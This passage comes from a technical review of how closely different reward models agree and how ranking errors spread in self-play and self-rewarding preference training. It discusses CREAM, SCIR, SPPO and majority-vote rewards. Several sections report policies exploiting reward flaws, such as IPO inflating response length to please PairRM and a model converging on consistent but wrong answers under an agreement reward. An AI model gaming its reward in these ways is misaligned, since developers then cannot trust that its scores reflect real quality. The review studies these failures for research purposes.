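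The raw scores were not comparable. Across the tokens that all ten models share, the models' average scores ranged from about −30 to 17, and one model's scores had a variance below 0.001. The researchers therefore compared ranks, using Kendall's tau. The correlation was positive for every pair of models, but its strength varied considerably.

A second test used about 7,500 things, people and concepts from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two items to rank higher. Each item was an answer to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept. The mean tau between two reward models was 0.55, so on average two models ordered about 78% of item pairs the same way. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first.

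The reward models agreed less with people than with one another. Their mean tau with the website's ranking was 0.29, which means that about 65% of pairs were in the same order, and individual models ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. This is only a rough measure of the models' error, because the website's visitors saw pictures, could judge by any standard they liked and were not a representative sample. But it shows that reward models can agree on rankings that a particular group of people would not give.

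*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* uses a regression to predict how strongly two reward models' token rankings correlate. It tests four kinds of similarity: whether the models share a base model, whether they share a developer, how close they are in size, and how close they are on the RewardBench leaderboard. Each factor predicted the correlations on its own. The best combination was leaderboard position (coefficient 0.69) and base model (0.05), which together explained 80% of the variance. A later paper by some of the same researchers reports that base model alone explains 27%.

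The small coefficient for base model is only weak evidence that base models matter little. Leaderboard position results from the base model, the data and the training method, so including it as a predictor can hide their effects. Position also overlaps with model family in this sample. The models in positions 2, 3 and 5 all started from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and those in positions 10, 11 and 12 from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

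The analysis's measure of leaderboard closeness may add to the problem. It is 1/(1 + d), where d is the difference in position, so it gives 0.5 for neighbors but only 0.05 for positions 2 and 20. It equals 1 only when a model is compared with itself. If the analysis kept those self-comparisons, which always have a correlation of 1, they would make leaderboard position look more important than it is.

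### The same data with different base models

Two of the ten models offer a better comparison because they have the same developer and preference data but different base models. One started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and the other from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "love", and the Llama version to forms of "freedom". Their lowest-ranked tokens differed even more. The Gemma version's were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama version's were mostly fragments of computer code.

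The 2025 paper attributes this last difference to training that stressed harmlessness in one model and helpfulness in the other. But both models were trained on the same preference data, so the base model is a more likely explanation, though the models also differ in size.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up on this contrast in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using word lists from psychology for two broad kinds of value. "Agency" covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and "communion" covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". The researchers tested the same ten reward models with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models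 ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing.

The difference also appeared at the top of the ranking, which matters most for best-of-n. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model.

The researchers then looked for the same difference in the base models, before any reward training. They used the relation behind DPO, in which the log ratio of two models' probabilities acts as a reward. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it probability q, then log q − log p is the reward that would turn Gemma's answers into Llama's, up to a scale factor and a constant. The difficulty is that tokens neither model would ever write can have enormous ratios. Christian and colleagues therefore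 weight the log ratio by the average probability:

score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p).

A token with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 has a log ratio of 1.39 and a score of 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35. A token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9, five times as large, but its score is about 0.000003.

By this measure, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between a Llama 3 model and a Gemma 2 model. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. The difference in agency and communion also appeared in the probabilities of the two smaller models before instruction training, so it goes back at least to pretraining.

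### How much preference data removes the difference?

To test whether reward training removes this inherited difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B, using the same Bradley-Terry loss, data and training settings for both. On about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models narrowed early in training, but it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through and never closed.

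The amount of data mattered more than its source. When the training was repeated with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the gap. The HelpSteer2 comparison of losses used only 6,766 pairs, so its reward models may retain much more of their base models' preferences.

More data did not always remove the differences between base models. A reward model based on Qwen2.5 3B favored communion words more than the Gemma version did, and its gap from the Llama version remained at the largest data size. The two released models described above still differed after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved some of its preferences.

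These experiments measure the average ranks of two groups of words, so even if the gap closed, two models could still rank individual words differently. The runs also used fixed random seeds, so they don't show how much the gap would vary between seeds. However, chance is unlikely to explain the overall direction, because the pattern is consistent across ten independently released models.

Two reward models with the same base model and data can disagree noticeably just because one stopped training earlier. At the checkpoint after 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, the Llama version's token ranking had a tau of about 0.75 with its final ranking, so the rest of training reversed the order of about one token pair in eight. For the Gemma and Qwen versions, tau was about 0.85.

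Base models may also influence rewards through word frequency. A pretrained model learns which words are common, and a reward model may carry some of that into its scores. In the 2025 study, more common English words tended to get higher rewards. For the question about the greatest thing ever, this held for eight of the ten models, and for five of them after the researchers accounted for how positive each word was.

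### Base models and accuracy on longer responses

Reward models usually score responses that are very different from one-word answers. Ahrabian and colleagues tested 40 base models on RewardBench, which contains ordinary chat answers, solutions and refusals. With the same data and regression loss, the overall score ranged from 53.9 for a 1.7-billion-parameter Falcon model to 88.1 for gemma-2-9b-it. Size explains some of this range, but replacing the usual Llama choice with the best alternative of similar size still improved the score by 3% to 14%.

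Models with almost the same overall score could have quite different strengths. The table shows two reward models that started from 8-billion-parameter Llama models. One started from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3, and the other from Tulu 3 SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 that the research institute Ai2 fine-tuned on example answers.

| Base model | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
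|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 84.3 | 93.9 | 75.4 | 86.6 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 84.2 | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 |

By the same calculation as for the training losses, these category scores imply that the two reward models disagree on at least 3.1% and at most 31.5% of the benchmark, although their overall scores differ by only 0.1 points.

A reward model's score also depends on which training stage of the base model it starts from. A reward model trained from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9, and one trained from Tulu 3 SFT scored 84.2. Ai2 then trained Tulu further with DPO and with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Reward models that started from these later versions scored 81.6 and 80.2. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences slightly weakened other abilities. The drop was measured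 in one family of models, but it shows that even the later training stages of a base model can change a reward model's rankings.

Accurate reward models can still share errors, which makes them agree more often than they would if their errors were independent. Ahrabian and colleagues took their ten best reward models, which had different base models but the same training data, and sampled 50 of the tasks that these models most often got wrong. Three doctoral students judged each task, and their majority choice matched the benchmark's answer 98% of the time, so most of these were real errors that several models shared.

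### The random seed

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues measured the effect of the random seed on reward models. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, with a different seed each time. This gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The pretraining seed controlled both the starting weights and the sample of text that the model saw, so the copies also differed slightly in their pretraining data.

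The 25 models had almost the same accuracy. On TL;DR, a Reddit summarization task, the largest models averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On Helpfulness, a set of conversations with an assistant, they averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The reward models' top-ranked responses differed much more. The table shows how often two reward models ranked the same response first out of 16, where chance agreement is 0.06.

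| Model size (parameters) | TL;DR, different pretraining seeds | TL;DR, same pretraining seed | Helpfulness, different pretraining seeds | Helpfulness, same pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.447 | 0.695 | 0.406 | 0.620 |
| 770 million | 0.394 | 0.651 | 0.413 | 0.579 |
| 3 billion | 0.400 | 0.567 | 0.436 | 0.547 |

Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often than models that didn't in every case, which is why Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles from different pretraining runs. But even with the same pretrained model and the same preference data, two of the largest reward models chose different summaries for 43% of the posts. Larger models were more accurate in this experiment, but agreement within a pretraining seed fell as the models grew, and agreement across pretraining seeds showed no consistent trend.

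With only two responses, top-1 agreement is the same as pairwise agreement. The largest TL;DR models agreed on 78.1% of pairs when their pretraining seeds differed and on 85.9% when they shared one. If two models were each right 71.4% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree on only 59.2% of pairs. At that accuracy, by the disagreement formula from the comparison of losses, two models with different pretraining seeds would both be wrong on 17.7% of pairs, or about 62% of each model's errors. Models with the same pretraining seed would share about 75% of their errors.

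These estimates are rough because the accuracy figure uses pairs that people had labeled, while the agreement figure uses summaries sampled from the policy. Some of the apparent errors must also be mistakes in the labels, and two good models would both be marked wrong on those pairs.

### How different are the chosen responses in quality?

Top-1 agreement counts two reward models as disagreeing whenever they choose different responses, even if the responses are almost equally good. Eisenstein and colleagues also scored each model's chosen response with the other reward models, which shows how much the disagreements matter. The following figures are for the largest TL;DR models.

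| Number of summaries | Reward from the model that chose | Reward from models with the same pretraining seed | Reward from models with different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 2 | 1.309 | 1.245 | 1.159 |
| 16 | 2.449 | 2.256 | 2.023 |
| 64 | 2.881 | 2.631 | 2.349 |

Choosing the summary that a reward model scores highest out of 64, instead of taking the first one, raises that model's reward by 2.208. Models with a different pretraining seed score the chosen summary 1.676 higher than the first one, which is 76% of that gain. The share is also 76% with two or 16 summaries. For models with the same pretraining seed, it stays between 89% and 90%. Top-1 agreement across pretraining seeds falls as the number of summaries grows, but the share of the gain stays the same, so many of the extra disagreements must be between summaries that both models score highly.

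A simple statistical model fits these numbers well. Suppose that two reward models' scores for the responses to a prompt follow a joint normal distribution with equal spread and correlation ρ. When one model picks its favorite, the other should see a fraction ρ of the gain, regardless of the number of responses. The chance that they order two random responses alike is

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

With ρ = 0.76, this gives 77.5%, close to the measured 78.1%. With ρ = 0.89, it gives 84.9%, compared with the measured 85.9%. Two reward models with fairly highly correlated scores can therefore still often rank different responses first.

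In best-of-n, replacing one of these reward models with another therefore often changes the selected response, but usually not to one that the first model scores badly. The remaining 24% of the gain still matters because it does not carry over to a model with a different pretraining seed, and training a policy on that reward encourages the policy to increase it.

### Agreement falls during policy training

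The figures so far concern responses from a policy before reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained policies on TL;DR, sampled five summaries per prompt after every 2,000 training steps, and measured the Spearman correlation between pairs of reward models on those summaries. The correlation fell as training went on, most when the KL penalty was weak. It was also lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds than for pairs that shared one.

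They attribute this to the policy moving away from the kinds of text in the preference data. The labels provide less information about how to score this new text, so the reward models extrapolate from their training, and each can do so differently. The comparison of KL penalties supports this explanation, because a weaker penalty lets the policy move further.

The rank correlation may have fallen partly because training made the five summaries more alike in quality. Small differences between reward models would then reverse the summaries' order more often, even if the models were no less accurate than before. A rank correlation alone cannot distinguish this effect from a loss of accuracy. Scoring a fixed set of varied responses alongside the new ones would help, as would reporting how far apart the five scores are.

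The experiment is also old for this field, and its largest reward models have 3 billion parameters. Its design is still useful because only the seed varies. Released reward models usually differ in seed as well as everything else, so when they are compared, some of the difference attributed to data or base model may come from the seed.

### A reward built from written criteria

Researchers can also measure agreement between reward models of different kinds. Gaebler and colleagues turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as whether a response overstates its certainty. A language model scores each response on the 89 criteria most useful for the experiments, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. The same language model also ranks a set of responses, and the researchers set the weights by fitting the weighted sum to those rankings.

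The rankings of three such rewards, each built with a different language model, were compared with those of established neural reward models. On prompts that test the balance between helpfulness and avoiding harm, the rewards built with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B agreed with the neural models about as well as the neural models agreed with one another. The reward built with GPT-OSS 20B agreed less closely, and agreement was lower on the other kinds of prompts.

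All three cases used the same criteria, so the choice of language model affected the rankings here too. The comparison does not show how, because each language model supplied both the scores and the rankings used to set the weights. The results also suggest that agreement on one kind of prompt is a poor predictor of agreement on another.

### Measured agreement

Agreement depends heavily on which responses are ranked. Ten released reward models had a mean tau of 0.55, and T5 models that differed only in their seeds had a tau of 0.56. The released models ranked items as different as "The Holocaust" and "Unconditional love", while the T5 models ranked summaries that one policy generated for the same post, which are much harder to tell apart. The similar taus therefore don't show that changing the seed has as much effect as changing the data, base model and developer together.

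Narrowing the range had the same effect in the EloEverything results. The tau between the reward models' rankings and people's rankings was 0.29 over all items, but only 0.19 among the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest.

The table gives the main measurements, all of which concern the order of responses to the same prompt. The T5 figures are for the 3-billion-parameter models.

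| What differed | What was ranked | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, base model, size and developer, across ten released reward models | About 7,500 things, people and concepts as answers to one question | Mean tau 0.55 | *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* |
| Pretraining seed | Two summaries of a post | 78.1% in the same order (tau 0.56) | Eisenstein and colleagues |
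| Fine-tuning seed only | Two summaries of a post | 85.9% in the same order (tau 0.72) | Eisenstein and colleagues |
| Pretraining seed | 16 summaries of a post | Top-1 agreement 0.400 | Eisenstein and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning seed only | 16 summaries of a post | Top-1 agreement 0.567 | Eisenstein and colleagues |
| Pretraining seed | 16 replies in a conversation | Top-1 agreement 0.436 | Eisenstein and colleagues |
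| Fine-tuning seed only | 16 replies in a conversation | Top-1 agreement 0.547 | Eisenstein and colleagues |
| Length of training (step 4,000 and step 9,578) | One-token answers to one question | Tau about 0.75 for Llama, 0.85 for Gemma and Qwen | Christian and colleagues |
| Kind of reward model (written criteria or neural) | Responses to prompts about helpfulness and harm | For Gemma and Qwen, similar to agreement among neural models; lower for GPT-OSS | Gaebler and colleagues |

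## Why does agreement between reward models matter for self-play training?

Self-play preference optimization trains a policy on preference pairs built from its own responses. No person checks these pairs, so the policy learns from whatever ranking a model produces. If two reward models rank the same pair differently, one of them would give the policy a wrong label, unless the responses are equally good. Comparing reward models can therefore help find unreliable labels without human review, but it misses errors that the models share.

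### One round of training

In each round of self-play training, the current policy generates several responses, often five, to each of several thousand prompts. Another model or the policy itself scores them, and DPO trains the policy on the best and worst response to each prompt. The updated policy then generates new responses for the next round.

Methods differ in what does the ranking. The simplest choice is an external reward model, which developers train beforehand and keep fixed.

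A pairwise preference model instead estimates the probability that one response beats another. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use a small one called PairRM, with 0.4 billion parameters. Its preferences can form a cycle, so they score each of five responses by its average result against all five. Their algorithm, SPPO, treats training as a game between two copies of the policy, in which the copy with the preferred response wins. It keeps the best and worst responses but replaces the DPO loss with a separate loss for each response y:

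loss = (log[π(y | x)/πₜ(y | x)] − η(P(y) − ½))²,

where πₜ is the policy at the start of the round, P(y) is the average probability that y beats the five sampled responses, and η sets the size of the update. A response that wins 70% of the time should become more likely, and one that wins 50% of the time should stay as likely as before. DPO, by contrast, gets the same label from a near-tie as from a clear win.

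In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the policy ranks its own responses. The original method prompts the policy to grade each response. Other versions use the implicit reward from DPO, log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)], which needs no grading prompt. The original method worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. According to Wu and colleagues, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% after the first round to 20.4% after the third, although its average response also grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters.

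### From a ranking error to a wrong label

If the reward model ranks a worse response above a better one, DPO trains the policy to favor the worse one. Let Δ be the better response's implicit reward minus the worse one's. A correct label pushes Δ up with strength σ(−Δ), and a reversed label pushes it down with strength σ(Δ). At Δ = 0 both strengths are ½, so if a fraction ε of the labels is reversed, the average upward push is ½(1 − 2ε). With 20% of labels reversed, this push is 40% weaker than it would be if every label were correct.

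That calculation assumes the errors are random. A ranking that favors long responses makes systematic errors, so the policy learns to write longer responses.

Using the best and worst responses makes reversals rarer, because their scores are far apart. The joint normal model that fitted the T5 seed experiment shows by how much. Suppose two reward models' scores have correlation ρ, and the first model puts a gap of g standard deviations between two responses. The second model's gap then averages ρg with a variance of 2(1 − ρ²), so the chance that it reverses the order is

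Φ(−ρg / √(2(1 − ρ²))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For ρ = 0.76, the value for T5 models with different pretraining seeds, the chance is 20% at a gap of 1 and under 3% at a gap of 2.33, the average gap between the best and worst of five. Averaging over all the gaps that occur, the second model would reverse 22.5% of random pairs but only about 5.6% of best-worst pairs.

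Two reward models may still rank different responses best and worst, as A and B did in the five-response example, but their pairs will seldom contradict each other. The wide gap does not protect against errors that both models share. If both score long responses too highly, the longest response is likely to be near the top of both rankings, and pairing the top-ranked response with the bottom-ranked one makes the longest more likely to be the chosen response.

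### How repetition compounds errors

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds with each of three losses, using PairRM to rank responses. One of the losses was IPO, which pushes the gap between the chosen and rejected responses toward a fixed size. GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's responses with its own on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The table gives the length-corrected win rates in percent. The starting policy had a win rate of 17.1% and an average response length of 1,676 characters.

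| Loss | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length after round 3 (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 | 2,189 |
| IPO | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 | 2,163 |

With PairRM as the judge, every round beat the one before it for all three losses, and the final IPO policy beat the final SPPO policy. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, IPO got worse after the first round and DPO got worse after the second. Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited PairRM's preference for long responses. IPO's responses grew from 1,693 characters after the first round to 2,660 after the second. A small bias in the ranking can grow like this because each round samples from a policy that the previous round already pushed toward the bias.

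SPPO and DPO produced responses of about equal length, so length does not explain why SPPO did better. SPPO's smaller updates for near-ties may partly explain it, but the two losses also differ in other ways.

The problem is more direct when the policy ranks responses by its own implicit reward. The chosen response then has the higher implicit reward by definition, so DPO only widens the existing gap. If the policy ranks a pair incorrectly, training on that pair makes the error larger, and only what the policy learns from other pairs can correct it.

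### CREAM: softer labels when rankings change

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) address this problem by comparing the current policy's ranking of responses with the previous round's. They reason that two responses of similar quality will often swap places between rounds, so a low Kendall's tau between the two rankings suggests that the labels are unreliable. They soften the labels by an amount that depends on tau.

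The derivation starts with a penalty on confidence. Let Δ now be the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and the rejected response, with

D = −log σ(Δ) and R = −log σ(−Δ),

where D is the DPO loss for the pair as labeled and R is the loss for the pair with its label reversed. The penalty is D + R, which is lowest at Δ = 0, where the policy treats the two responses as equally good. Adding λ times the penalty to the DPO loss gives

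D + λ(D + R) = (1 + λ)D + λR.

The two weights add up to 1 + 2λ. Dividing by that sum does not change which policy minimizes the loss, and it leaves

C·D + (1 − C)·R, with C = (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ).

This is DPO with a soft label, the same label smoothing that *GRAM* uses, with 1 − C in place of ε. Training therefore moves the gap toward log[C/(1 − C)] = log[(1 + λ)/λ] instead of widening it without limit. With λ = 0, C is 1 and the loss is ordinary DPO. With λ = 0.5, C is 0.75 and the gap settles at log 3, about 1.1. As λ grows, C falls toward ½ but stays above it.

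To choose λ, Wang and colleagues use the share of response pairs that the two policies order oppositely. (Their formula for λ counts pairs ordered alike, but the rest of the derivation needs the opposite.) Without ties, τ = 1 − 2λ, so λ = (1 − τ)/2. They then replace the exact weight with an approximation for small λ, C ≈ 1 − λ, which gives

C ≈ (1 + τ)/2.

This is the pairwise agreement between the two rankings. The approximation is good when the rankings mostly agree and poor when they don't:

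| Tau | λ | Exact weight (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ) | Weight used (1 + τ)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| −0.22 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |

A weight below ½ gives the reversed label more influence than the original one, which no value of λ in the derivation allows. The method also averages the weight over all prompts, so every pair in a round gets the same C, whether or not the two policies disagree on it. In practice, CREAM is label smoothing whose strength depends on the average agreement between rounds.

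### CREAM's results

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on about 3,400 human-written examples and then ran up to five rounds with five responses per prompt. The table shows average accuracy on five question-answering and math benchmarks. The last column is for a policy that learned from an external reward model, with help from the correct answers to the training questions.

| Round | Self-rewarding | CREAM | External reward model |
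|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 80.2 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| 1 | 81.0 | 81.7 | 83.1 |
| 2 | 80.7 | 83.4 | 82.1 |
| 3 | 79.3 | 83.7 | – |
| 4 | 75.6 | 83.1 | – |
| 5 | 68.6 | 82.7 | – |

Ordinary self-rewarding lost more than 11 points by the fifth round, while CREAM kept most of its gain. The weaker Llama 2 fell from 49.4 to 40.1 in two rounds of self-rewarding but rose to 50.5 with CREAM. The external reward model raised Llama 2's score to 59.4, so CREAM's softer labels helped much less than the external model's better ones.

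Simpler alternatives also helped Llama 3, though less than CREAM. After two rounds, ranking by the average reward of three policies trained with different learning rates gave 81.3, as did multiplying the DPO loss by 0.25. A version of CREAM with a fixed weight, chosen from five values between 0.1 and 0.9, scored the same. The largest of these values, 0.9, is close to the 0.92 that CREAM used in its second round, so if CREAM's advantage over the fixed-weight version is more than chance, it probably comes from changing the weight between rounds.

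The first round is hard to interpret. The paper's breakdown of training prompts gives an average C of 0.39, but another table gives 0.73 for CREAM at the same stage. If C was 0.39, the loss would have trained the policy mostly on reversed labels, yet accuracy improved.

In the first round, the previous policy is the reference policy, so its implicit reward is zero for every response. Wang and colleagues use its plain log-probability instead, so the tau behind that first weight compares two different kinds of score.

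The agreement figures also conflict. For ordinary self-rewarding in the first round, the paper reports an average tau of −0.22 and an average Spearman correlation of 0.36. But for rankings of five responses, the average Spearman correlation can be at most about 0.1 when the average tau is −0.22. One of the two figures must be wrong, and if it is tau, the first-round weight was wrong too.

The paper also reports how often both policies picked the same best response and the same worst response. Two random rankings of five responses would match on both 5% of the time. With ordinary self-rewarding, the policies matched 3% of the time in the first round and 12% in the second. With CREAM, they matched 19% and then 59% of the time. Some of this increase would occur even if CREAM's labels were no better, because soft labels limit how far the policy moves, and a policy that moves less will agree more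 with its previous version.

### Two rankings from one policy

A single policy can also rank responses in two ways, by judging them in words and by its implicit reward. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared the two rankings during self-rewarding training of Mistral-7B. The rankings disagreed on 49.5% of newly sampled pairs after the first round, 50.3% after the second and 52.5% after the third.

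Two unrelated rankings would disagree on half of all pairs, so the policy's judgments contained almost no information about its implicit reward. The judgments were probably less accurate than the implicit reward, since they ordered only about 50% of RewardBench pairs correctly, which is about what guessing would achieve.

Their method, SCIR, uses a consistency loss that pulls the two preference probabilities toward each other. The loss also penalizes uncertain predictions, because otherwise the probabilities could agree by both being 50% for every pair. SCIR applies the DPO loss only to pairs that both rankings order the same way. To make the judge more reliable, Zhou and colleagues average its answers over two prompt templates and both orders of the responses. Unlike the methods above, SCIR picks two of four responses at random instead of taking the best and worst.

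The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for policies that started from Mistral-7B.

| Source of the labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy as judge | 10.7 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Policy's implicit reward | 10.7 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 14.2 |
| External reward model (Skywork) | 10.2 | 12.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
| SCIR | 10.8 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 24.9 |

SCIR did better than an external reward model trained on human and model-labeled preferences. However, its responses doubled in length, from 953 to 1,941 characters, and the benchmark's length correction may not fully remove the effect of this increase.

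It is also unclear how much the agreement filter contributed. In a test on the third round, the win rate fell from 24.9 to 22.4 without the filtered preference training and to 22.7 without the consistency loss. Zhou and colleagues attribute the first version's remaining improvement to the consistency loss alone, so that version seems to have dropped the DPO loss altogether. The test therefore does not compare DPO on agreed pairs with DPO on all pairs.

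RewardBench gives more direct evidence for the filter. The policy's labels were more accurate on pairs that both rankings ordered the same way than either ranking was on its own, even without the consistency loss. But for the instruction-tuned Mistral model without that loss, accuracy on the agreed pairs fell from round to round, so agreement became a less reliable sign of a correct label.

### Errors that a policy confirms by repeating them

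Self-rewarding is also common in reinforcement learning on math problems. The policy answers each question many times, and each sample gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan et al., 2025) analyzes what happens when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose 10 of 16 samples give the same wrong answer, 4 give the right one and 2 give other wrong answers. The 10 samples get 1 instead of 0 and the 4 get 0 instead of 1, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. If only 6 samples shared the wrong answer and 4 were still right, 10 rewards would be wrong. This rule therefore reinforces a mistake more strongly when the policy makes it more consistently.

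In experiments with artificial reward errors, Tan and colleagues kept the total error constant and varied only whether the errors rewarded wrong answers or withheld rewards from right ones. Rewarding wrong answers did more damage, which is a reason to be cautious when a label is doubtful.

RLER takes the majority vote over samples from several policies, so a mistake that one policy favors must also outnumber the other policies' answers to win the vote. It gives partial rewards when the combined vote is uncertain, and at the end it merges the policies into one. In the first version of the work, *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL* (2025), two policies with eight samples each averaged 37.5% on six math benchmarks. A single policy that voted over 16 samples averaged 33.0%, so the relative gain was 13.6%. A single policy trained on verified answers averaged 38.9%. The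 later version reports a gain of 6.2% over the best self-rewarding baseline.

RLER keeps some minority answers because the right answer may be among them when the majority is wrong. On questions with a wrong majority, the average reward error was 65.5% when the policies trained on all samples and 50.5% with RLER's selection. A filter that required agreement, keeping only the majority answers, gave an error of 100% because it removed every answer that could have corrected the error, and the wrong answers that remained all got a full reward.

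### Filtering the tasks

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the choice of training data matters more than the reward. It uses a different form of self-play, where one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model writes short Python programs and predicts their output. A data gate admits a program only if it runs and prints the same output twice. The reward for a prediction is based either on the program's real output or on agreement, which is the share of 16 sampled predictions that match that prediction.

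With the gate on, accuracy rose from 14% to 71% with the real output as the reward and to 67% with agreement as the reward. With the gate off, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward. When agreement was the reward, agreement nearly reached its maximum within about 200 steps while accuracy was close to zero. The model had learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right.

Ambiguous programs received higher rewards than clean ones because agreement was easiest to reach on them. Agreement would therefore have been a poor filter, since it would have favored the data the gate was meant to remove.

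When the gate let through 5% of the failed programs, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on test programs hardly changed. Test accuracy was still 65% when the gate let through 20% of failed programs but 0.4% when it let through 40%, so a developer who watched only test accuracy would have had little warning.

The gate generally does more than the reward to prevent collapse, but a correct reward can be enough if the tasks themselves are unambiguous. On a simple artificial language in which every program has exactly one output, models without the gate stayed near their starting accuracy of 53% when the reward was correct, but fell to 38% and 18% with an agreement reward.

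These results support strict filtering, but the filter runs the program rather than relying on a model to rate it. Most preference training involves requests that can't be tested this way, such as requests for advice or a summary.

### Should a policy train only on pairs that reward models agree on?

When two reward models are equally accurate and every pair has one right answer, each model is right on half of the pairs they order differently. Their labels on those pairs are no better than coin flips, so filtering the pairs out removes noise without losing useful labels.

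Discarding the pairs on which two reward models disagree improves accuracy on the remaining pairs less when the models share errors. If two models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs and are right on 84% of those. The T5 summarization models shared many more errors than independent models would. By the earlier estimate, filtering would raise their accuracy from about 71% to about 77% with different pretraining seeds, and to about 75% with the same seed.

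The rankings of a policy and its previous version are even less independent. CREAM's policies agreed on 92% of pairs in the second round, while Wang and colleagues put the ranking accuracy of such policies at 70% or less. If both figures held for the same pairs, two successive policies would both be wrong on at least 26% of them. Accuracy on the agreed pairs would then be at most 72%, so filtering would gain about two points.

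Comparing a policy's reward rankings with those of a more independent model seems to help most when the policy is weak. Replacing the previous policy in CREAM's comparison with an external reward model raised Llama 2's average accuracy after one round from 48.8 to 50.2, but made almost no difference for Llama 3.

Filtering can also discard correct labels. Suppose the model that supplies the labels is right 80% of the time, the second model is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Discarding the 44% of pairs on which they disagree raises label accuracy from 80% to 86%, but 73% of the discarded labels are correct. If the second model only guesses, as Mistral's judge nearly did, the filter discards half the pairs and leaves label accuracy unchanged.

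Two reward models disagree most often when the responses are close in quality, so discarding the pairs they disagree on leaves mainly easy comparisons. A policy that has already learned to avoid obviously bad responses may gain little from more of these. If a developer can afford some human labeling, the disputed pairs are good ones to label.

A second reward model may filter out few of the usual best-worst pairs. At the correlation measured for the T5 models, it would reject about 6% of them, compared with more than a fifth of random pairs. A developer who already samples five responses and keeps the best and worst gets most of the protection against reversed labels without a second model. The filter is more useful with random pairs, or late in training, when the correlation between reward models has fallen.

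A fair test of filtering by agreement would train the same policy on equal numbers of unfiltered pairs and pairs whose ranking the reward models agree on. It would include both random and best-worst pairs, and people would check a sample of the labels. The numbers should be equal because filtering also reduces the amount of training, which can by itself slow the decline that self-rewarding policies show after several rounds.

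## Do different reward models agree on which prompts are hard?

A developer can use a reward model to rank prompts as well as responses, and then choose which prompts to train on. Xiao and colleagues found that two reward models ranked prompts in a fairly similar order, and that policies improved more when trained on the highest-scoring prompts. Reward models that agree about prompts may still disagree about responses, and it is unclear whether low scores identify difficult prompts.

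### Average reward as a measure of difficulty

Xiao and colleagues ranked about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts by difficulty. They sampled ten responses to each prompt x, scored them with the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 ("Skywork" below), and averaged the rewards to get D(x). They treated prompts with a lower D(x) as harder.

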